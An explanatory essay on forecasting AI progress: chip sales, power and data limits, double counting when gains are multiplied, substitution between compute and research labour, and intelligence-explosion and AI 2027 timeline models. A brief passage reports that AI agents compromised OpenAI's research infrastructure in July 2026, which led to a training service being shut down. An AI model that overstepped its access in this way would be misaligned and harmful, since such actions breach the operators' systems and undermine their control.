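The clearest slowdown so far is in new chip computing power, which grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate has halved.

Sales growth slowed after 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off an exceptional rush to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip. Sales still grew exponentially, at 2.5× a year, and show no sign yet of leveling off. A forecaster who mistook the slowdown for the midpoint of an S-curve would have expected sales to double only once more, because a logistic curve's growth rate has halved by the time it reaches half its ceiling. Quarterly sales instead rose about tenfold between early 2024 and mid-2026.

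Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. But according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled because the newer ones were also faster.

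Supply seems to be a tighter limit than demand. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The hourly price of renting a chip had also risen by about 30 percent that year, whereas a shortage of customers would have lowered it.

### Power and construction time

*AI in 2030* projects that the largest training runs will need about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Only the biggest power plants generate that much. Epoch AI concedes that runs beyond a few gigawatts might be impossible to organise by then. But developers can spread a run over several sites, and they can add power quickly with solar panels and batteries or with gas generators that don't connect to the grid. The report estimates that AI as a whole will use 1.2 to 2.4 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, depending on the calculation.

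AI's power use is still rising quickly. The chips covered by Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw over 10 gigawatts, excluding the rest of the data centre. By July 2026, Epoch AI put AI's total power use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company expects at least 10 in 2027. If capacity reaches 12 gigawatts that year, it will have grown 2.5× a year since 2025, down from about 3× in each of the two years before that.

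Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so construction plans give some view of the near future. Between August 2024 and mid-2026, the computing power of the largest site doubled every seven months. Epoch AI's June 2026 list of planned sites shows slower growth, with a doubling about every ten months. On that list, the largest site's computing power rises from the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026 to 2 million in October 2027 and 3.7 million in January 2028, when Meta plans to bring its Hyperion site to that size. At the earlier pace, it would reach about 6.5 million by January 2028.

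Companies may still expand other sites faster than planned, and they can link several sites for one training run. The plans could also fall behind. Even on the slower schedule, the largest site would grow more than twofold a year.

### Data

Human-written text is the resource closest to running out. *AI in 2030* estimates that the public stock is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens and that training datasets grow 2.7× a year, so the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030, perhaps before 2027. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold, but at that growth rate they would delay exhaustion by only about 2.3 years.

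The more important substitute is *synthetic data*, text that models generate themselves. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers and keep the correct ones. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose developers turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of training data. Synthetic data also require more computing power, because a model has to generate and check them before training. It is less certain how well this works where answers are hard to check.

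Recent evidence from inside a leading company weakly supports continued growth. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of the obstacles several times. The public can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). The conclusion also covers only half the time that a hundredfold increase in time horizons would take at the latest rate.

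### The share of the world's chips in one training run

The limits can also be tested together by checking whether two measured trends can both continue. Training compute has grown 5× a year, while the computing power of new chips grows 2.5× a year. Longer training runs can't make up much of the difference. Training runs now last about two months, and developers have little reason to extend them because a rival who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. The largest run must therefore use a growing share of the world's AI chips.

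*AI in 2030* estimates that a leading training run uses about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it is running, and treats the rest as room for growth. If training compute grows 5× a year and capacity grows 2.5×, that share doubles every year. Starting from 3 percent, a single training run would need 96 percent of the world's capacity after five years.

| Growth in training compute | Growth in capacity | Share after three years | Share after five years | Time to 100 percent |
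|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 2.5× a year | 24% | 96% | 5.1 years |
| 5× a year | 3.3× a year | 10% | 24% | 8.4 years |
| 4× a year | 2.5× a year | 12% | 31% | 7.5 years |

The second row uses the growth of the stock of chips since 2022, which includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in the stock will slow towards that rate, so the first row is the better guide to the long run. The growth in training compute is less certain than it looks, because companies now disclose little about their largest models. The largest run Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the trend had continued, some run by November 2026 should have used about eight times as much.

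The trend would have to slow well before a single training run used all of the world's AI compute. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and AI developers use most of their compute to run models for customers. A training run that starts at 3 percent of the world's compute and doubles its share each year would need more than a company with 15 percent has in a little over two years.

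The leading companies can postpone a slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. They would hold about 80 percent within five years, and after that they could grow no faster than chip production. For compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030.

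A hundredfold increase in training compute could fit within these limits. At 5× a year, it would take 2.9 years, and one run would then use about 22 percent of the world's capacity under the assumptions in the first row of the table. *AI in 2030* forecasts a thousandfold increase, which would take 4.3 years at the same rate and bring one run's share to 59 percent. A share that large is hard to imagine with several companies competing for the same chips, unless chip production speeds up or the increase takes longer.

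Once the leading companies can no longer give their largest training run a bigger share of computing capacity, growth in training compute should slow rather than stop. If that share stayed constant while capacity grew 2.5× a year, a further hundredfold increase in training compute would take five years instead of 2.9. If spending on chips stopped growing, the same money would still buy about 49 percent more computing power each year at the recent rate of improvement. The amount of capacity added per year would then take 11.5 years to grow a hundredfold.

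## When gains in separate fields can be multiplied

A forecaster who expects several trends to continue still has to combine them correctly, which is the subject of premise 4. Gains multiply when the components are factors of one defined quantity and the forecaster measures each with the others held fixed. The computing power of a data centre is a simple case:

computing power = number of chips × performance per chip

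Ten times as many chips, each four times as fast, give forty times the computing power. Multiplying megawatts by performance per watt, or dollars by performance per dollar, gives the same total, but both factors have to come from the same pair. A new chip that is twice as fast and twice as expensive has the same performance per dollar as the old one, so multiplying the number of chips by performance per dollar would miss the gain in speed.

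Computing power already includes performance per chip, so multiplying the two counts the improvement in chips twice. In the example, this mistake would turn a 40× gain into 160×. The error also compounds. If performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, counting that improvement twice inflates the result 4.9-fold after four years and 54-fold after ten.

Gains in separate parts don't multiply when the total is the sum of those parts. If panels and batteries each make up half the cost of a solar installation and both costs fall to a third, the total cost also falls to a third, not to a ninth.

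A gain in one input can also raise the output by a smaller factor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. When inputs are simply multiplied together, each has an elasticity of one, so a hundredfold gain in any input raises the output a hundredfold. With an elasticity of one half, the same gain raises the output only tenfold.

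### A million-fold gain in four years

David Sacks forecast a million-fold gain in All-In's *Trump's First 100 Days, Tariffs Impact Trade, AI Agents, Amazon Backs Down* (2025), a podcast episode that Speak AI has transcribed. He said that algorithms, chips and data centres were each improving or growing by three to four times a year. That is roughly tenfold in two years and, as he correctly pointed out, a hundredfold in four. Three hundredfold gains multiply to a million. (The rounding matters: at exactly 3× a year the product is about 530,000, and at 4× it is almost 17 million.)

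Sacks's third factor overlaps with his second. He first described the growth of data centres by their number of chips, which he expected to rise from 100,000 at Elon Musk's Colossus site to several million within a couple of years, and by their power supply. Neither measure includes the speed of a chip. But when he multiplied the gains, he listed "the algorithms, the chips, and then the raw compute that's available", and raw compute already includes the improvement in chips. If raw compute grows a hundredfold, that is the total gain from hardware, so multiplying by another hundred for better chips counts their improvement twice.

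The measured growth rates give a much smaller gain from hardware.

| Component | Sacks's gain in four years | Measured growth | Gain in four years at the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100× | 1.49× a year in performance per dollar | 4.9× |
| Data centres | 100× | 2.5× a year in the computing power of chips sold | 39×, including better chips |
| Both together | 10,000× | 2.5× a year | 39× |

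The 39× is the product of a 4.9× gain in performance per dollar and a roughly 7.9× increase in spending. Multiplying 39 by 4.9 again would give 193×, but it would count the gain from chips twice. Sacks's rate for chips was also high. He based it on Nvidia's product generations, which come out roughly every year, and said each was three or four times better than the last, "depending on how you measure it". Some generations have improved that much on some measures, but performance per dollar has risen far more slowly on average.

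On the most charitable reading, Sacks's third factor is the number of chips, as in his first description. The three factors are then separate, and their product is the world's computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. He also said the gain would be split between lower prices, a higher performance ceiling and more total computing, so he wasn't promising any one user a model a million times better.

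This reading fixes the logic, but the rates are still too high. If hardware grows 39-fold and algorithms improve a hundredfold, as Sacks assumed, the total gain is 3,900×. The whole stock of chips has grown faster, by 3.3× a year since 2022, and at that rate hardware would contribute 119×. For the total to reach a million, algorithms would have to improve by 10× to 13× a year.

That is faster than Sacks assumed but close to the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, which is 10× a year with a very wide range. Compute for the largest training runs has grown 5× a year, so the same guess implies a 6.25 million-fold gain in their effective compute over four years. A million-fold gain in effective compute is therefore not absurd, but it depends mostly on software progress and on whether that progress can be multiplied by growth in compute.

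### What software progress contains

Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, points out that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" to mean whatever progress remains after they account for compute. Multiplying this remainder by the growth in compute reproduces past progress because the remainder is defined that way. This doesn't show that the remainder has a single cause, or that it would have grown at the same rate with less compute.

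In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) tries to break the remainder into its components. He stresses that he has never trained a language model. He starts with the core learning algorithm, which includes the network's design and the method of adjusting its parameters. The largest advance was the Transformer, the network design that replaced older ones in language models from 2017. Apart from this and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, he estimates that the efficiency of core algorithms has grown less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.

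His estimate allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes, and a guess of 2× for everything else. This part of software progress is 30 percent a year, close to the 25 percent in the worked example.

Byrnes attributes the rest to several other sources. One is better data, including material from paid experts and text generated by stronger models, which also makes distillation possible. Another is techniques that let models handle much longer texts, a gain he considers important but cannot quantify. Other techniques, such as training models to reason step by step, add abilities that an efficiency figure describes poorly. The last source is tuning software for particular hardware. This can bring large gains over a careless first version, but the gains are limited because a chip can't do useful work more than 100 percent of the time and a number can't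 take up less than one bit.

Byrnes expects double counting in hardware tuning. In his first example, a company uses 60 percent of its chips' peak speed in a training run. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation falls to 40 percent. Its engineers then restore it to 60 percent. The company may record this as a 1.5× gain from better software, but it uses its chips no more efficiently than at the start, and anyone tracking its compute has already counted the additional chips in full.

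In his second example, a company buys chips that can calculate quickly with less precise numbers, and its staff adapt the training method so that the model performs almost as well. Training becomes 1.3 times cheaper. This single gain required both the chip designers and the programmers, but the new chips' higher peak speed already includes it. Counting it again as software progress would wrongly give 1.3 × 1.3, or 1.69×.

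Byrnes suspects this kind of double counting in a widely cited guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that such improvements are worth about 4× a year. At that rate, training would become 16,000 times as efficient in seven years, which Byrnes does not find credible. Commenters replied that Amodei was describing the present rate, not the whole period. Byrnes changed his wording but still reads the passage as implying a gain of at least 3,000×. Another possible explanation is that Amodei's 4× includes gains in hardware and in the efficiency of running models on it, since he notes that an older estimate of 1.68× a year left these out. If so, a forecaster who multiplies the 4× by progress in chips counts hardware twice.

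Cost comparisons can also lead to double counting. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent about $73 training a model called nanochat to match GPT-2, which he estimates cost roughly $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from core algorithms, 2.5× from tuning and 8× from better data, though he chose these numbers to fit the total and didn't check them in detail. Whatever the exact split, multiplying the whole 600-fold fall by the improvement in chips would count hardware twice. An earlier study of the cost of running models, which Byrnes cites, avoids this by dividing out the fall in hardware prices, leaving software progress of about 3× a year.

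One commenter who replied to Byrnes collected utilisation figures for large training runs and found 30 percent in 2019, 55 percent in the best case in 2024 and 39 percent for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. These figures support Byrnes's idea that much tuning only compensates for the difficulties of larger clusters. But the same commenter also listed many algorithmic changes that Byrnes had left out, including an optimiser said to be worth about 2× by itself. After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate for core algorithms from 3–5× to 10×.

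Another commenter objected to the categories. Reasoning training lets a small model match a larger model that lacks it, which is an efficiency gain by the usual definition. It also made new kinds of training data useful, so part of the gain belongs to both algorithms and data. Byrnes answered that he was only asking whether these advances explained the published rates, not dismissing them. His 30 percent figure therefore describes a narrow category and should not replace estimates of overall software progress.

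Sometimes the gains from hardware and software can't be separated, even in principle. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded the chip research firm, argues that designing the model, its low-level code and the chip together can turn several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. He says, for example, that DeepSeek designed its model for Nvidia's Hopper chips, so Google's chips run it poorly. Joint design may well produce very large gains, but a gain that depends on one combination of model and chip can't be multiplied by the improvement in a different chip.

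### Improvements that overlap

Gains within software can also overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Removing the improvement in how the network keeps its internal values within a stable range had the largest effect, multiplying the compute needed by 1.87. Removing a better way of encoding each word's position multiplied it by 1.44, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

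They then removed four improvements together, which left a model close to the original Transformer. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a total gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. When they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older network design that processes text one word at a time, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping old parts into a modern car one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed. Their method similarly kept the other components at their modern settings, so the measured gains don't apply to a sequence in which all the components changed together.

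A larger overlap between algorithms and data appears in an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026). They combined seven model designs from 2019 to 2025 with seven public datasets from the same years, trained the resulting models with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and judged them on a set of fairly easy tests. At the largest scale, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

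Patel and Han describe the effects of the model and the data as mostly independent, since adding a fixed contribution for each explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. Even so, the gains don't multiply in full. Measured separately, they are 1.24× a year for models and 1.51× for data, which multiply to 1.87×. Changing both together, from the 2019 design and data to those of 2025, gave only 1.57× a year. Over six years, that is about 15×, compared with 44× from multiplying the separate gains. The tests were noisy and the models small, but even the upper end of the joint estimate, 1.65× a year, gives only 20× over six years.

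Because of these shortfalls, a forecaster should use a measurement of the combined gain where one exists, especially if the alternative is to multiply the gains from a long list of improvements that researchers have tested separately. Large gains from software are still possible.

### Efficiency gains that grow with compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a single efficiency gain. This assumes that better software saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. In other experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. In a revised version of the paper, the figures are 7.9 and 29.

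The gain grows because the Transformer makes better use of additional compute. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues fit a power law to the part of the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9. This part falls in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The efficiency gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's, so it grows as C^0.39. By this rule, a thirtyfold increase in compute raises the gain 3.7-fold, about as much as it rose in the experiment.

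The 2022 correction to model size and data also matters more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate both effects to the compute of 2023, about 10²² operations, then add the smaller improvements and a literature estimate for mixture-of-experts models. They find a total gain of 3,360× since 2012, or 2.1× a year. Measured in logarithms, 88 percent of that gain comes from the two changes that depend on scale. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a gain of 22,000× from historical models, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

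This forecast extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, which used less than 10¹⁷ operations. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, the total would fall to 485× or rise to 35,860×. Gundlach and colleagues did not run their own experiments on data, mixture-of-experts models or reasoning training. Their evidence that efficiency depends on scale is fairly strong for LSTMs and small Transformers, but the size of the effect at the frontier is very uncertain.

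When a design's efficiency gain over an older one keeps growing, the growth can be mistaken for repeated inventions. Suppose developers keep the same mixture-of-experts design and only increase its training compute. Gundlach and colleagues project that its efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63 percent a year. They assume that its gain over an ordinary modern Transformer stays at 2×. Neither measurement is wrong, but the first shows rapid progress even though nobody has improved the software.

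Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the paper's first version to separate the two effects. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400× along the historical path of rising compute (doubling about every seven months), but only 155× for a run fixed at 10¹⁸ operations (about every 13 months). Even the 155× gain comes almost entirely from the one-time switch to Transformers. Forethought adds that mixture-of-experts gains probably grow with scale too, citing estimates of 7× and 20× at large scales instead of the constant 2×. According to a reply to MIT FutureTech's research summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studies also underestimate mixture-of-experts models unless they use the best balance of data and parameters for each design.

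However, scale dependence can't explain all software progress. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and better data is a more likely cause. One of Byrnes's commenters adds that comparing models trained with similar compute in different years should in principle reveal genuine software improvements, although the historical data are noisy. Some gains may even shrink with scale. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting data helps small models most, because large ones can absorb poorer data and suffer more from repeating a small dataset.

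Researchers also disagree about whether finding the best algorithms takes large amounts of compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest author from the University of Chicago reports that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. In a reply to its LessWrong version, a reader objects that the three largest were all first developed at tiny scale. But an algorithm discovered with little compute can still save far more compute in a large run than in a small one, so the gain from algorithms can still depend on the gain in compute, which matters when multiplying the two.

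If efficiency depends on compute, a forecaster can't change the growth rate of one without changing the other's. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. For example, if the only software gain is the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, and the C^0.39 rule holds at every scale, efficiency appears to grow 1.9× a year when training compute grows 5× a year. If growth in compute slows to 2.5× a year, growth in efficiency slows to 1.4×, and the combined gain after five years is about 580×. A forecaster who treats the 1.9× as an independent trend would predict about 2,200×. Both figures measure gains over the LSTM. A developer who already uses Transformers would gain 98×, all of it from compute.

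## Bottlenecks, shared causes and feedback between fields

If software efficiency depends on training compute, slower growth in compute also slows software. The same thing happens whenever a job needs several technologies and some improve more slowly than the rest. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, describes the simplest case. Suppose a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

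1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 80 percent of a job becomes 100 times as fast, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.8/100, or 0.208, of the original time, which is a speed-up of 4.8×. Even if that 80 percent took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 5×. A hundredfold speed-up is impossible if more than 1 percent of the original work still takes as long as before.

AI chips have a bottleneck of this kind. Nvidia's data-centre chips have become about 62 percent faster each year, but their memory has improved by only about 23 percent a year. After ten more years at these rates, calculation would be about 124 times as fast and memory about eight times as fast. A program that now spends half its time on each would run only 15 times as fast and would spend 94 percent of its time on memory.

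Amdahl's law assumes that extra work on one part of a job can't replace work on another. Often it can to some extent. A researcher with few chips, for instance, can plan each experiment more carefully. Economists describe this with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K and L are the amounts of two inputs, such as computing power and research labour, and a is the weight on K. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of one limits output no matter how much the other grows. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and output can keep growing without limit even if one input is fixed.

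The table gives the increase in output when the two inputs have equal weights and only one of them grows.

| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Output when one input rises 100× | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10× | None |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7× | 1,024× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0× | 32× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0× | 2× |

The formula extends to any number of inputs and has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles the output. In the worked example, five components each grow 3.05-fold in five years, and the forecaster multiplies them to get 265×. If the components were inputs to this formula, output would grow only 3.05-fold, whatever the elasticity. The forecaster therefore needs a reason to believe that the components multiply, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip do, rather than combine like workers and machines in a factory.

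### Whether compute limits AI research

AI research needs computing power for experiments and labour to design and interpret them. If AI automates the labour, the supply of labour could grow a hundredfold while the number of chips barely changes. Researchers disagree about how much this would speed up software improvement and whether it could cause a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without additional hardware.

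Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to Epoch AI's argument that compute would soon stop such an explosion. Epoch AI cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argued that if AI research were similar, the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold. In Forethought's reconstruction, the substitution parameter ρ is about −0.4 and the inputs have equal weights, so software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2× to 100× today's pace.

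Forethought considers these estimates weak evidence about AI. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. They mostly measure short-run effects, before firms reorganise to use the extra labour. They also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

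It also objects that better algorithms reduce the compute each research experiment takes, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't let the same chips run more of those. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

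Forethought also finds a ceiling below 10× implausible, since abundant labour could improve every part of the process, from choosing experiments to stopping failing ones early. This is mainly a judgement, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers. Forethought concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent. It defines such an explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

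The dispute over ρ matters less if labour increases a hundredfold than if it increases 100,000-fold. Suppose software normally improves 10× a year, so a hundredfold gain takes two years. With 100 times as much labour, the same gain would take about six months using Epoch AI's ρ of −0.4, or about ten weeks using a ρ of zero, ignoring that each improvement is harder to find than the last. With 100,000 times as much labour, software would improve about 5.5 times as fast with a ρ of −0.4 and 316 times as fast with a ρ of zero.

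Data from AI companies have not settled the question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from decisions at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. A stronger response to the price change implies a higher elasticity. They estimated it at about 2.6, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. If the two have equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour alone would make software improve about 35 times as fast.

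They then tested the sceptic's version, in which the important input is the number of experiments run at close to the size of the largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimated elasticity was about zero. In that case, a hundredfold increase in labour alone would not speed up software progress.

Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on research compute and wages are limited. For example, they had to assume that research compute was a constant share of training compute. An elasticity of exactly zero is also hard to reconcile with Forethought's point about the past ten years. But the two estimates come from the same companies and years, so the answer depends mainly on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

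### Errors with a common cause

Components can also rise and fall together because they depend on the same thing. Investment pays for chips, data centres, researchers, experiments and training data, so if investors lost confidence in AI, growth in all of them would slow at once. Security problems can have a similar effect. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

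A forecaster who multiplies five components has to decide how closely their errors are related. If each component grows 25 percent a year, the median forecast for their product after four years is 1.25^20, or about 87×. With ten years of data, the random-walk formula for older technologies gives each component's forecast a standard deviation of about 0.45 in natural log units.

If the errors in the five components are independent, they partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is 0.45 × √5, or 1.01, and the range within one standard deviation is 32× to 237×. If all five components have the same error, nothing cancels, so the standard deviation is 0.45 × 5, or 2.25, and the range widens to 9× to 820×.

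| Correlation between errors | One-standard-deviation range | Chance of less than 10× | Chance of at least 100× | Chance of at least 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32× to 237× | 1.6% | 44% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 15× to 496× | 11% | 47% | 8% |
| 1 | 9× to 820× | 17% | 47% | 14% |

Correlation between the errors barely changes the chance of a hundredfold gain, because the median is already close to a hundred, but it makes extremely large and extremely small gains at least ten times as likely. The forecast figure also depends on whether the forecaster reports the median or the mean. With fully shared errors, the median is still 87×, but a few enormous outcomes raise the mean to about 1,090×.

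The errors in AI's components are probably correlated, but not fully. A company with a fixed amount of compute can move it from one use to another, so a setback in one area may help the rest. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. Within a week, the number of chips allocated to those models fell by 59 percent, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the decline.

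### Research that speeds up research

All these calculations keep the growth rates constant, but AI can speed up the research that improves it. If this effect is strong enough, each doubling takes less time than the last and growth becomes faster than exponential.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the condition with a simple model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Further improvements are harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Software efficiency in the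 model then becomes infinite after eight months, which is impossible for any real technology.

The outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson express this as r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

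If the first doubling takes a month, a hundredfold gain takes 2.6 months when r is 3, 6.6 months when r is 1 and about 18 months when r is 0.7. Software could therefore improve a hundredfold in a year and a half even with returns too low for an explosion, provided that automation first cut its doubling time to a month.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. According to Eth and Davidson, Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards for gains that these figures exclude, such as new capabilities, and estimate that r is roughly 1 to 4.

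However, the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may have caused much of the software progress. Allowing for a fixed stock of chips, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, so it is unclear whether progress would accelerate or die out. Training a new model also takes months, but they suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, might allow a training run that takes a third of the time and uses ten times as much effective compute.

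*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a single measure of returns hides a bottleneck because it treats many copies of a weak AI as equivalent to one strong researcher. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could match a leading scientist. The paper's model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it does with each unit of compute. In the model, people remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do if only efficiency improves, and the same compute is spread over more tasks if only capability improves.

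If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited compute, research output can rise by at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which gives a limit of 62× when α is 80 percent. Under Amdahl's law, the limit would be only 5×, because extra work on automated tasks can't make up for any of the human ones.

In this model, an explosion requires the returns to both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimate for capability, based on METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths, is 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22). The central estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, on which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of simulations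 with the slowest progress produce an explosion, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth do. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so a limit on that compute would lower the odds.

Feedback also has to speed up most of the components to have its full effect on a forecast that multiplies their gains. With five components each growing 25 percent a year, a hundredfold gain takes 4.1 years. It would take 2.1 years if AI doubled the pace of all five, but 3.4 years if AI doubled the pace of software alone.

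### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known forecast with this kind of feedback is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. A supporting model estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of a human AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

One version of the model extends METR's 80 percent time horizon from 15 minutes in 2025 until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. The two main forecasters set very different thresholds, of 1.5 months and ten years. Each gave about 40 percent probability to exponential growth and about 40 percent to a "superexponential" curve on which every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived a formula for this curve. It can be written as

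H(t) = H₀ × 2^n, where n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

H₀ is the initial horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time, α is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last, and n is the number of doublings by time t. If T₀ is 4.5 months and α is 0.1, a hundredfold increase takes 23 months, compared with 30 at a constant doubling time. A million-fold increase takes 40 months instead of 90. The horizon becomes infinite at 45 months.

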